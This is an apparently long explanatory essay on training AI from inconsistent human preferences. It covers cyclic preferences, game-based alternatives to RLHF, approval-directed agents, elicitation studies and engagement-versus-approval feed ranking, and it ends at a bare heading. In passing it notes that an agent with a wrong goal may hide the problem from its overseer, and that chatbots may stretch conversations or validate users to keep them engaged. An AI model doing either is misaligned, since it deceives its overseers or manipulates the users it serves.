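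In a simulation, Swamy and colleagues combined three groups with consistent preferences so that their pooled choices formed cycles. Self-play came very close to the exact equilibrium, while training with a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports a similar experiment with a cycle of three colours. The game-based method produced a language model that named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF produced one that always named the same arbitrary colour.

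Results on ordinary tasks are less clear. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, judge the summaries. Against the RLHF model, their best version won 60% of comparisons, plain self-play won 49%, and one poorly chosen setting of their method won 28%. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior. Self-play can also do worse when some labels are wrong. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some preferences at random, self-play matched the reward model on some simulated control tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a reward model averages out the errors.

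### Models that can represent a cycle

A preference model that reads two answers together can represent any cycle, but it needs a separate run for each pair, which soon becomes slow. A *general preference model* reads each answer once and turns it into a list of numbers, v. It then compares two answers with the formula

score of y over y′ = vᵀWv′,

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix, which means that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score. With two numbers per answer, we can picture the answers as points on a circle, each of which beats everything up to half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle.

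*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that small errors in W do little harm if training includes a suitable penalty. The chatbot's shortfall from the equilibrium is then at most proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

The circle has no room for an answer that beats all the others, because no point can have every other point within half a turn clockwise if they are spread all the way round. Adding more numbers per answer helps, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that a large enough cycle can defeat any fixed number. The paper's solution is to add an ordinary score r to the formula:

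score of y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′.

The first part represents a ranking and the second represents cycles, much as in Hodge decomposition. To test the model, the researchers took answers that people or AI systems had already rated on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked sets of three answers and judged each pair by a different criterion, so that the preferences formed a cycle. In some sets they added a fourth answer that beat the other three. The combined model learned these patterns faster and more accurately than the general preference model.

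It also did slightly better on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It scored 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, and 71.0% compared with 70.1% when both were larger. But this test mostly measures whether models can tell good answers from bad ones, which doesn't require cycles. Removing minor features of the design changed the score by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so some of the improvement may have little to do with cyclic preferences.

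### Letting one player answer second

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that random answers are undesirable when users need consistency. In their version of the game, a Leader answers first. A Follower then sees that answer and tries to write one the evaluator will prefer.

The Leader therefore does best by choosing the draft with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. Draft A wins 40% of the time against C, while B wins 30% against A and C wins 30% against B, so the Leader always writes A and has no need to randomise. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A, so someone who keeps asking for another draft sees all three in three tries. Suppose her cycle comes from three consistent rankings, with A her favourite on 40% of days and B and C on 30% each. Three independent draws from the equilibrium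 mixture would include that day's favourite only about 70% of the time.

To test this, Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model on a preference function built from five reward models with one vote each. The reward models favoured helpfulness, correctness, coherence, simplicity and brevity. For 57% of prompts, the resulting preferences among 20 answers contained a cycle. This percentage can be high even when few sets of three answers are cyclic, because 20 answers contain 1,140 such sets and a cycle in one of them is enough.

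By the same five votes, the Leader's answers beat those of an RLHF model 61% of the time and tied with those of Nash learning. The Follower's answers beat RLHF 66% of the time and the Leader's own answers about 60% of the time. But the Follower had a first draft to improve on, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of handling cycles.

A larger experiment used AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers. Adjusted for length, the Follower's win rate was 44.6%. A model trained from the same starting point by direct preference optimization, but on different feedback, had a win rate of 33.4%. But the Follower was worse at obeying instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It succeeded 61.9% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the other model and 67.5% for the starting point.

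### How much of the gain comes from handling cycles?

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* allows a better comparison, because it also reports self-play with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which can't represent a cycle at all. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval after three rounds of training. The chatbot was the same throughout, but the researchers tried preference models of two sizes:

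| Training | Smaller preference model | Larger preference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Self-play, ordinary reward model | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Self-play, general preference model | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Self-play, ranking and cyclic parts | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| The same, with the ranking part emphasised early | 44.8% | 41.9% |

Self-play with the ordinary reward model accounts for about 60% of the improvement in the first column and 85% in the second. With the larger preference model, adding a cyclic part made almost no difference until the researchers changed the schedule.

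That schedule mostly reduces the influence of cycles. Over the three rounds, it sets the ranking part at 2, 1.7 and 1.6 times its normal weight, and the cyclic part at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 times. With the larger preference model, the reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone, reached 38.7%, less than the ordinary reward model. The combined model may still score answers more accurately for other reasons, which could explain its lead in the first column.

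Swamy and colleagues also found that, in control tasks, self-play matched or beat training with a reward model even when a single true score determined all the preferences, so that there were no cycles. Much of self-play's advantage probably comes from repeatedly comparing the system's own latest attempts.

### Is a random answer what she wants?

If the assistant follows the equilibrium, the evaluator will prefer its draft to any given alternative at least half the time on average. If it always wrote A, she would prefer its draft to C only 40% of the time.

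But when she needs a reply to an email, nobody is looking for a draft that beats the assistant's. Against a rival picked at random from the other two drafts, A wins 55% of the time and the mixture wins 50%. The mixture's protection also lasts only until the assistant makes its random choice. If it writes B, she would prefer A 70% of the time, and knowing that the procedure was fair won't help her.

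If her ranking changes from day to day in the proportions above, the mixture gives her that day's favourite 34% of the time, while always writing A gives it to her 40% of the time.

The case for randomising is stronger when the cycle comes from a group. Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer that satisfies only some of them. It gives Ann, Ben and Cleo a turn each, but only because their preferences form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium always gives that answer, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. The college-admissions chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant, because the game also doesn't account for how much each choice matters.

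### Biases and borrowed cycles

The game doesn't distinguish biases from values. The dieter always takes cake at parties, so cake wins every comparison there and a player who proposes it can't lose. An AI without a reward function still needs an assumption about which choices are mistakes.

Leaving a cycle unrepaired can also let a bias affect what the assistant writes. Suppose again that the evaluator chooses C over A mainly because C is shorter, but doesn't want length to affect her judgment. Without this bias, she would usually choose A over C. A would then beat both other drafts, and the assistant would always write it. With the bias, the assistant writes B or C 60% of the time.

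It is also unclear whether these methods handle cycles in one person's preferences. Munos and colleagues define the preference model's output as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer, so a cycle in that output may not match any individual's preferences. Swamy and colleagues created cycles by pooling groups that were each consistent, Pásztor and colleagues did so by counting the votes of five consistent reward models, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* did so by switching criteria. None of these tests used one person's cyclic choices.

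When a cycle comes from several consistent rankings, finding out which one applies is usually better than playing the game's equilibrium strategy. That strategy would send Regenwetter's adviser to each of her three meeting places a third of the time, regardless of the day, but a student who knew her timetable could choose the nearest one every time.

AI judges may have mixed rankings too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, the half-lives of isotopes and the populations of American cities. No single ranking with independent noise could explain the models' inconsistencies, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. The paper suggests that the models have absorbed several coherent points of view. But explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which city had more people took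 the equivalent of almost five rankings. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, so at least some of those rankings must reflect ignorance. A chatbot trained to satisfy such a judge could learn to randomise between a right answer and a wrong one.

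## How can an AI seek approval from someone whose judgments conflict?

The two-proposer game takes an evaluator's comparisons as they come, including any she would withdraw after a moment's thought. Paul Christiano makes a different proposal in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which relies on what she would say after thinking. An *approval-directed agent* chooses each action in three steps:

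1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, predict the rating the evaluator would give it if she considered it at length.
3. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

In the easiest case Christiano considers, the agent can estimate the answer to any question posed in plain language. It estimates how highly the evaluator would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Because the agent predicts her rating, she seldom has to spend those hours, and one person can oversee many agents. The prediction can also assume that she has assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight.

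### Approving of actions instead of outcomes

An agent that pursues an outcome takes the action it expects to bring that outcome about, which in chess is the move most likely to win. An approval-directed agent plays the move the evaluator would rate highest, so it will pass up a winning sacrifice if she would still think it a blunder after hours of study. Because an action has to look good to both the agent and the evaluator, Christiano concludes that the agent's decisions can be no better than those the weaker of the two could make. He hopes to raise this limit by having the evaluator rate smaller steps, such as which line of play to analyse next, and by having agents help her judge their more capable successors.

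In return, he expects errors to do less harm. If the evaluator is bored and rates actions carelessly, the agent will do a careless job and she will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem from her. An approval-directed agent will also accept changes to its own design if she would approve of them, so early mistakes need not be permanent.

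Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* adds that judging an action takes much less reflection than judging a whole future. If an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the evaluator only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given what the agent knows, not find out where it is. The same essay points out that the agent doesn't need her values to fit a utility function, so her preferences could form a cycle. The ratings in any one decision still form a ranking, though, so her contradictions will show up as changes in the ratings when the question is asked differently.

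### The bridge

A sensible evaluator can still cause a disaster if her ratings ignore the stakes. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the evaluator knows whether it will. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for not crossing, so the agent crosses.

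Christiano offers two remedies and thinks the person rating the agent should probably use both. One is to judge the agent by what it knew, giving a high rating for crossing only if it knew that the bridge was safe. The other is to make the ratings reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1, waiting gets 0.999, and driving onto a collapsing bridge gets 0. If the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent waits.

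The second remedy requires an inconsistent evaluator to score very precisely, because the agent's decision depends on a difference of one-hundredth of the scale. Some people's repeated scores in PRISM varied by far more than that. The first remedy requires less precision, but the evaluator has to understand what the agent knew.

### What counts as one action?

Christiano argues that if an agent takes only steps that the evaluator rates highly, she will also approve of its behaviour as a whole, provided that she is coherent. People with cyclic preferences don't meet that condition. Quinn's self-torturer approves of each turn of the dial but would reject a plan to turn it all the way up. An agent that asks about one turn at a time will take him to the last setting, while one that asks about whole plans will stop earlier.

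The agent also has to decide what else the imagined evaluator can see. Draft A probably looks good to her next to draft B, but worse next to draft C. The description matters too, since Macbeth would rate "bravely taking the throne" above "murdering Duncan". To make people's answers fit the formula that the learner assumed, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the wording of the question, and people's stated preferences changed with it. An agent that predicts approval has to word its question somehow, so it can't avoid influencing the answer in this way.

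### How long should she think?

Christiano prefers that the evaluator reflect for a few hours at her desk under completely normal conditions, even though more thought might seem to settle these conflicts. He worries that a very long period of reflection would change her. She might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she is living in a simulation. A few hours under normal conditions are easier to predict and leave less time for her values to drift.

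Even a fixed time limit leaves much of "on reflection" undefined. Christiano accepts in his second essay that someone has to define both the phrase and the person it applies to, and he calls defining reflection a tricky philosophical problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) attempts a formal definition, which scores a course of events by how far the person endorses it, judged by her preferences at some final time T. The score depends on the choice of T. Designers must also specify how to find out what she endorses, which parts of the past count as open to revision, and how to combine her layers of preference. If the AI tried to learn all this from her behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would apply again.

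Christiano would rather have people do the reflection, for perhaps a week at a time, with help from existing AI systems. The agent would then learn from the judgments they actually reach. He considers it a big open question whether this would leave people well enough informed. But it does replace a philosophical definition with a procedure that researchers can test, and several groups have tested parts of such a procedure.

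### Ratings, comparisons or instructions?

Christiano's agent needs ratings, while most chatbot developers collect comparisons. Ratings can't form a cycle, which seems like an advantage, but they can hide a conflict in the evaluator's judgments. If she scores the three email drafts 70, 65 and 60, the developer gets a ranking and no sign that her comparisons would contradict it.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) suggests that comparisons may carry more information than ratings but cost more to collect. It proposes using both, by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary option, and describes a simple setting in which this gives more accurate scores than spending the whole budget on either. But the method still gives each option one score, so if the evaluator's ratings and choices truly conflict, it will average them. In tests on AI judges, Tripathi and colleagues also found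 that putting two answers side by side magnifies unimportant differences in tone and style.

A real conflict between a person's choices and their valuations is hard to tell from ordinary noise. Economists have often taken mismatches between the two as a sign that at least one fails to measure preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) develops tests of whether stable preferences plus random error could produce both the choices and the valuations.

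A third option is to let people explain what they want in writing. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the instructions people wrote for an AI with the choices the same people made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the written instructions did. The instructions fell furthest short for people with the least orthodox preferences, whose choices followed patterns like the Allais paradox. People misjudged which method worked better for them and often chose the less accurate one.

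### Asking the same question again

The most direct way to check whether an approval means anything is to ask for it again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers and repeat the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer "slightly better", they picked the same side 17 times out of 29 (59%), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. That leaves 34 out of 46 (74%) for the other comparisons. The paper then tested its models only on pairs in which someone had called one answer "much better", which gives cleaner data but leaves the close calls unexamined.

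Ghafouri and colleagues use repeated questions to find evaluators who have no view, and reworded questions to find views that depend on the framing. In their own small survey, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only in minor wording. They say that checking everything would cost too much, and suggest repeating a small subset of questions. They also note that neither check can catch a consistent misunderstanding. If an evaluator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", her answers will be stable but will measure the wrong thing.

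Neither check explains why an answer changed. After their kidney experiment, Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for the reasons behind their choices. An AI should treat those reasons with some caution, because people in Wu's experiment wrote justifications for answers they had not chosen.

### Thinking before answering, or afterwards

Researchers disagree about whether an evaluator should deliberate before giving a verdict. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model lead each person through a dialogue about how an AI agent should act, on the theory that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations by reflecting. It cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable.

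*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, does the reverse. Listeners first choose the better of two recordings, or mark both as good or both as bad. The software locks that answer before asking them to compare the recordings on six specific qualities. The researchers wanted an immediate judgment that listeners had not adjusted to match a later explanation.

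Both designs seem reasonable for their own tasks. A listener can hear at once whether a voice is pleasant, but judging whether a reply to a difficult email is fair takes her more thought. The dialogue is closer to what Christiano has in mind for an approval-directed agent, although the language model leading it has some influence over the conclusion.

### Allowing "no preference"

If a developer makes evaluators choose, even those with no preference will give an answer. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested how forced choice affects consistency, using real goods. Some participants had to choose from every set of items, while others could pay a small cost to defer. The researchers then checked whether anyone picked x over y from one set and y over x from another. They found no such contradictions in 72% of the 215 people who could defer, compared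 with 56% of the 130 who had to choose. Part of the gap may arise because people who defer make fewer choices that could contradict each other. But the choices they did make were generally more consistent on a variety of measures.

According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), few datasets of human preferences let people say they are indifferent, because that answer seems to give no useful information about the two options. When people can declare a tie, they do so mostly when the options are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and found a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs of nearly level chatbots. Discarding ties therefore makes people's preferences look more decisive than they are.

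"No preference" can mean that the evaluator is indifferent between two options or that she can't compare them. Gerasimou (2021) separated these cases in an experiment. If she is indifferent, an agent can safely pick either option. If she can't compare them, a wrong pick could matter a great deal to her, so the agent should leave the choice to her.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some judgments conflict only because the first one rested on a bad prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after any buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained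 on immediate ratings, and the rest used one trained on ratings given after a simulation of what would happen next.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. A language model supplied the training feedback for both and simulated the outcomes, but people gave the ratings in the table.

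This shows that hindsight helps when there is a fact to discover, such as a screen's resolution, but helps less when the outcome depends on luck. If someone rates the drive across the bridge afterwards, 99 times out of 100 she will have arrived safely and may well approve. Her ratings will steer the agent correctly only if the one disaster gets a low enough score to outweigh all the safe trips. Hindsight therefore makes Christiano's second remedy essential and his first harder to follow.

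It also doesn't settle which of two conflicting judgments the agent should follow. The dieter approves of the cake at the party and disapproves of it the next morning, though she knows all the relevant facts both times. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people once in the moment and again after they have seen the consequences. With both answers, an AI can at least detect this kind of conflict.

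### Pointing out the contradiction

An AI could show the evaluator that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and ask which judgment she wants to change. This leaves the decision to her, unlike the repair methods that drop the weakest preference. Economists have tried this approach with choices between gambles to find out whether people regard their own contradictions as mistakes.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. People accepted standard rules, such as transitivity, 85% of the time and deliberately perverse ones 10% of the time. The participants then chose between gambles, and whenever they broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball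 (2020) used a similar procedure for hypothetical retirement investments. After 596 students had the chance to reconsider, their choices became more consistent with almost all of the rules.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. People tended to correct violations of only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Standard reward models assume both. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects, but didn't test transitivity. People showed no such tendency for the independence condition that the Allais paradox violates. The researchers suspect that people don't notice breaking some of the other rules because those rules are too complicated.

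In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the perverse rules, whose inclusion may have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They also let people revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if she kept the choice and rejected the rule. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional. Intentional violations of transitivity also outnumbered mistaken ones.

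The two results can both be right, because Herweg and colleagues chose gambles in which someone might break the rules for a reason, such as avoiding regret. Together, the results suggest that an AI should ask about a contradiction without assuming that the person will want to remove it. If the AI presents consistency as the obvious standard, more people will probably revise their choices, whether or not they had good reasons for them. If the evaluator keeps her cyclic preferences after being asked, the AI still has to choose a draft.

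### When she changes her mind after training

Suppose the evaluator reviews her cyclic preferences and decides that she was wrong to choose C over A. By then, the AI may already have learned from those choices. In the forum thread *Which of these five AI alignment research projects ideas are no good?*, a commenter suggested flagging contradictions for the person to resolve, and the original poster replied that "rewarded is rewarded". If the new judgment is the true one, the earlier rewards should be revised, but the AI has already been trained on them.

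Adding the new judgment to the data does very little. If she compared A and C 100 times and chose C on 60 of them, one more vote for A raises its share from 40% to 40.6%. She would have to repeat the corrected judgment 100 times to bring A up to 70%. The developer could instead relabel the old choices and refit the reward model, but the chatbot would still have the habits it learned from the old scores. To remove those, the developer would have to keep snapshots of the chatbot, return to one from before the mistake, and retrain it with the revised rewards. According to the thread, the size of modern models makes this difficult.

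An approval-directed agent should, in principle, be easier to correct. In one version that Christiano describes, the evaluator can rate any action at any time, including past ones, and the agent updates its predictions. It recalculates the expected ratings for each decision, so a better prediction changes what it does next. A chatbot trained by RLHF doesn't predict her approval before it answers, so correcting it requires retraining.

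When a rater revises her labels, the developer has to decide what the revision means. If the rater has noticed an error, the old labels were wrong. If her ranking of the drafts varies from day to day, the old labels were right when she gave them, and she may return to them next week.

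## Is it better to curate by approval than by clicks?

Social media feeds already learn from inconsistent people on a very large scale. A feed's algorithm predicts how a user will respond to each post, then puts the posts with the strongest predicted response at the top. Platforms call these responses *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Ranking by engagement assumes that people want whatever holds their attention, the same assumption that keeps the smart pantry stocked with Doritos. *Curation by approval* would instead choose posts by what people say they endorse.

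### Refilling the chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of chips, so the host, meaning well, refills it. She finishes that one too, and goes home wishing she had eaten less. Similarly, a platform run solely for its users' welfare could still make them worse off, because it can observe what they do but not what they get out of it.

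Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the last one appealed to it. The reflective self can end the visit only when the last post didn't have this effect. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep her there. Four numbers describe the situation:

- **v** is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
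- **W** is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time a post takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps her scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, which give her nothing and cost her W each. So

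time = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, she stays away. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform tries out more and more moreish posts:

| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

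As a platform makes its content more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, its data show a user's visits getting steadily longer until she suddenly gives up the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises her time on the app leaves her with no benefit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If no post hooks her but q rises to 0.8, she again sees five posts per visit, and her benefit is 10 instead of 1. The average length of her visits is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to distinguish them.

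Moreishness isn't always bad either. If the posts that hook her are also somewhat more valuable to her (v = 3 + p), her benefit is highest when p is about 0.29. Time spent can also be a misleading measure of value even when the impulsive self isn't involved, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

Engagement is therefore a good guide for some content but a bad one for other content, and a platform needs further evidence to tell which is which. It could survey people about whether longer visits leave them more or less satisfied. It could count how many people visit, since a feed that is hard to stop scrolling may hold some users longer while driving others away. Or it could insert a break into the feed and see how many people leave when they reach it.

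### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet and their own reactions, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

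The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political sides, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Users were barely more likely to want tweets like the algorithm's (0.06), and among political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The selection that kept people on the site longer was therefore not always the one they preferred, but this was mainly true of political tweets. The results don't show that the algorithm made people's feeds worse overall, and readers reported feeling slightly happier (0.12) as well as angrier after its tweets.

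Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed curated by approval. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see. These were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's choices. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People seem to object to political hostility mostly when it targets their own side.

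This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the simulated feed. It also had very few tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have approved of civil tweets from their opponents. Users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets tied. In one variation, Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

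### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that gave people real recommendations. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train two sets of models, one for each kind of preference. In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts about articles, and most then received a recommendation based on one kind of preference or the other. The results below are for the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations would have differed. All rows except the first show scores out of 7.

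| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The models for ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other models were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Everyone had to read the recommended article even if they hadn't chosen it, so the higher ratings didn't come only from people who were keen to read it. But each person received only one article, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep coming back to a feed of articles they were less likely to open and enjoyed less.

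### Some clicks are closer to approval than others

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their broader values. In autumn 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed.

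People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts that fit those values less well (−0.15). This mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication again found a clear mismatch for Democrats, but found a slight match for Republicans. These figures are only indirect evidence of what people want to see, since someone who cares deeply about tradition may not want to read many posts about it.

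Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the mismatch. Posts people liked and reposted generally fit their values, but posts they replied to fit much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argued with a post could therefore get more like it, and argue with those too. The study didn't test this loop directly, and its data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

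X may have since weakened the effect. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He wrote that X had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

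If this explanation is right, a platform can move towards curating by approval without asking its users anything, by giving more weight to reposts and less to replies. People usually endorse what they repost, while a reply may mean they disapprove.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users state their values directly, using sliders for the same 19 values, and re-ranked their feeds to match. The new order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement-based one (the average rank correlation was 0.06). But the more sliders people used, the harder it was for them to recognise the resulting feed, which would make it hard to correct their settings. They identified feeds based on one value 72.6% of the time and feeds based on several 61.5% of the time.

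### How far ahead must a user plan?

A user can also try to steer an engagement-based feed by choosing her clicks carefully. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to start each item, but her impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The platform tries to maximize the time she spends, and learns what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses.

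One of Shirali's examples is someone who puts on music while she works. She wants calm music, but the platform would rather play her favourite singer, who distracts her and keeps her listening for longer. Suppose a calm item is worth 1 to her and one by the singer 0.8. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 0.8 at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the platform learns from this and she gets 1 at every later step. Let γ be how much she values each step relative to the one before. Refusing is better when

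γ/(1 − γ) > 0.8/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali turns γ into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so she has to look more than five steps ahead. In general,

horizon needed = r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting)),

where r is the value of each item to her. If the singer were worth 0.95, she would need to look 20 steps ahead. Steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, because each refusal costs her a lot and gains her only a little at each later step. A user with a shorter horizon accepts whatever the platform plays, and it has no reason to change.

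A signal that takes a little effort makes this easier. Suppose she can click a button to show that she isn't interested, and the effort lowers her payoff by 0.05. She no longer has to refuse the singer completely. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, she can accept the singer just under half the time and the platform will still do better by playing calm music. Her first step is then worth about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.35 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.25. The button should take little effort, because it wouldn't help at all if clicking it lowered her payoff by 0.4.

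These thresholds apply when users like her are too rare to influence what the platform plays by default. If such users are common enough, the platform will cater to them even if they show less foresight. The model also assumes that she knows what each item is worth to her and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. Real users can't be sure that a refusal has registered, so they may need more patience than the formula gives.

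Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. An engineer may want a quick answer from a chatbot that earns more from long conversations. A therapy chatbot may keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

### Do people mean what they say they want?

Stated approval can mislead too. Someone may ask for serious news because she wants to be the kind of person who reads it, or because it sounds better to a researcher. Khambatta and colleagues' participants may have felt better off after the finance tips partly because they thought they ought to.

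Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this bias by asking 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to design a news feed for an invented person. Participants prioritised values such as accuracy and diversity, but they also kept posts that the person would find entertaining or relevant. They found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. This suggests that people don't want a feed of only worthy articles, even when they choose carefully. But the sample was small, and the researchers had excluded anyone whose stated preferences matched their behaviour. People may also be more high-minded when choosing for somebody else than for themselves.

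Surveys also produce far less data than clicks, and nobody can rate every post they see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop with 18 experts from platforms and research institutions, concludes that signals other than engagement have much unrealised potential but are hard to use at scale because of problems with data quantity and quality. For now, approval is probably more useful as a check on clicks than as a replacement for them. A platform could ask a sample of users which kinds of posts they regret, then rely less on engagement when ranking those.

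### Who speaks for the reflective self?

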